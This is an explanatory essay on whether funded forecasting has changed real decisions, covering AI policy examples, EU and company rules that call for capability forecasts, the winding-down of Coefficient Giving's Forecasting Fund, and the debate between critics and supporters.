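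The organisers' practical advice mostly concerns the officials. They usually had little trouble finding policymakers eager to try new analytical methods. But *Forecasting in the Czech public administration*, an earlier set of findings, describes officials as crucial to success if they are curious and think in probabilities. Officials were reluctant to put probabilities in one chapter of a long document that had none elsewhere, so the organisers recommend choosing issues that will get a separate discussion and report. They suggest three to ten pages on a handful of questions, with the forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers. They also advise forecasters not to accept a badly framed question just because a client asked it.

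The earlier findings suggest using two groups of forecasters. A public tournament with attractive, short-term questions would identify talented people, and a smaller group of proven forecasters would then answer policy questions quickly, since an official who has to advise a minister within days can't wait for a tournament.

The best public example of forecasts changing a decision about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, says it partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund better AI benchmarks. Forecasters had predicted that models would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, and the tournament showed that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't resolve the main disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving told the institute that these results had played a role in its decision,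 and cited the tournament in its public call for applications.

Those forecasts turned out to be too low, but they were good enough for this decision. A funder deciding whether to pay for harder tests needs to know that the current ones will soon be too easy, and whether that happens in two years or four makes little difference.

Rosenberg also says the institute has influenced AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and has advised senior US national security officials. He says he can't publish many details because they are confidential, though the institute has shared case studies with its funders. The Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, says it has informed decisions at leading AI companies and is advising a British minister's team on a central policy. It's reasonable for such clients to want secrecy, but outsiders can't check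 what the clients would have done anyway. The people making these claims also earn their living from forecasting.

Google DeepMind's published 2024 research on testing models for dangerous capabilities included professional forecasters' predictions of when future models would reach particular results. The company evidently wanted and read these predictions, but publishing them doesn't by itself show that it changed a test or a safeguard in response.

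### Rules that call for forecasts

A rule can create demand for forecasts even if no manager is curious about them. Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on aggregate forecasts. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for matching safeguards to capabilities, called for informal forecasts of whether further work would improve a model's test results before the next full round of testing.

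Both rules link the forecast to a decision. A company that expects to reach the next tier in six months has a reason to start building the safeguards now, and one that expects better test results soon has a reason to leave a wider safety margin. But neither rule requires an outside platform or a scored track record. A company's own staff can write the estimate. They may know more than outsiders about the next model, but they may also have more reason to say that danger is far off.

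### The case against paying for forecasting

Coefficient Giving announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which became inactive on March 30. The fund had supported platforms, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to promote forecasting in high-stakes decisions. It made $15.9 million in grants in 2025, according to a commenter in the debate after the announcement. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. Forecasting projects will presumably now compete more directly with other ways of achieving the same goals.

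An essay by Marcus, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, set off the debate. Marcus estimates that effective altruist funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and asks what they got for it. Other charitable programmes can show results such as hens out of cages, lives saved from malaria or AI legislation that passed. Marcus sees little evidence of forecasts leading to "demonstrably better decisions", and thinks forecasting continues to attract money because its supporters enjoy it as a game. In this view, funders started with a tool and then looked for problems it might solve.

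The most persuasive point is that demand for forecasts seems weak. Prediction markets aren't hard to build, so organisations that badly wanted forecasts would probably have found someone to build them one. The founder of Cultivate Labs, which built the Foretell, INFER and RAND platforms, says that the company and its predecessor have worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks. By this account, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because nobody used the predictions, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Acting on a forecast might have required a manager to admit a mistake or give up some control.

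A supplier has an interest in blaming its clients, and departing clients don't always give their real reasons. But if the account is roughly right, better scoring rules and more accurate forecasters won't help much. Cheaper AI forecasts won't either, unless cost or delay kept people from using forecasts.

Another complaint is that the questions are too narrow. Senior officials tend to think about a few possible futures and what would lead to each, and a 63% chance of one small event is hard to fit into that kind of thinking. Foretell and INFER tried to solve this by combining narrow forecasts into broader assessments. Public platforms also need questions that attract volunteers, but a useful question may be dull, confidential or about one organisation's internal plans.

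Critics also think the money would do more good elsewhere. A grantmaker choosing between two AI safety projects may learn more from a specialist who spends three months on the subject than from 50 people who spend ten minutes each. Marcus goes further and suggests simply asking three smart people.

### What supporters say in reply

A researcher who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform answered that asking a few smart people is itself forecasting, and that people know it works because of research on forecasting. Most of the benefit of a crowd comes from the first five to ten people. In the platform's data, averaging the forecasts reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and small adjustments removed about 60% of what was left. Together these would cut the error by about 84%.

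The same researcher now uses forecasts of effect size whenever calculating how many people to include in a social science experiment. The smaller the expected effect, the more people are needed, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many. The decision is small, but the forecast reaches the person making it in time and directly changes the number of participants.

Supporters also object to being asked which decisions a forecast changed. Few people could name a decision that changed because of a particular essay or think-tank report, yet funders pay for both. Rosenberg compares the institute's work to that of organisations such as Epoch AI and Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread thinly over many readers. A fairer test might be whether a forecast changed somebody's mind about an important subject, since that could affect many later choices. This argument is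 reasonable, but it applies equally to research, so it isn't a reason to fund forecasting over research.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are the supporters' strongest example. They have influenced people's careers and donations, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario written partly by experienced forecasters, reached a very large audience. However, the most influential of these forecasts came from individuals and small teams who published long arguments, so they are better evidence for funding forecasting in general than for funding platforms. Rosenberg largely accepts this and thinks forecasts work best alongside in-depth research.

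Participants in the debate agreed more than the essay's title suggests. The Swift Centre's representative thought funders had probably spent too much on forecasting, and had put most of the money into platforms and research instead of helping decision-makers. Rosenberg said the impact so far had fallen far short of what he had hoped for. The superforecaster at Founders Pledge found that people at institutions often valued the process more than the probabilities. Writing a question forced them to say what they were worried about, and comparing answers revealed disagreements they might otherwise have missed.

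The size of the benefit is hard to estimate. If the $15.9 million of grants in 2025 influenced $1 billion of spending on AI, they would pay for themselves by making that spending 1.6% more effective. Marcus distrusts such arguments because people are bad at estimating small percentages, and multiplying one by a large enough budget can justify almost anything.

The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform suggested tracking the money instead. Suppose an organisation spends $100 million a year, uses forecasts in programmes that account for 10% of that, and moves a fifth of those programmes' money because of the forecasts. The forecasts have then redirected $2 million. Someone would still have to judge whether the new uses were better, but the $2 million figure is much easier to check than a figure of 1.6% of $1 billion.

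The same researcher is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. An organisation could run a simpler test on itself. Before seeing a forecast, the person making the decision would write down their own probability, their plan, and the probability at which they would change it. They would then read the forecast and record whether they changed the plan. If no plan had changed after 20 decisions, the organisation could stop buying forecasts on those subjects or ask different questions.
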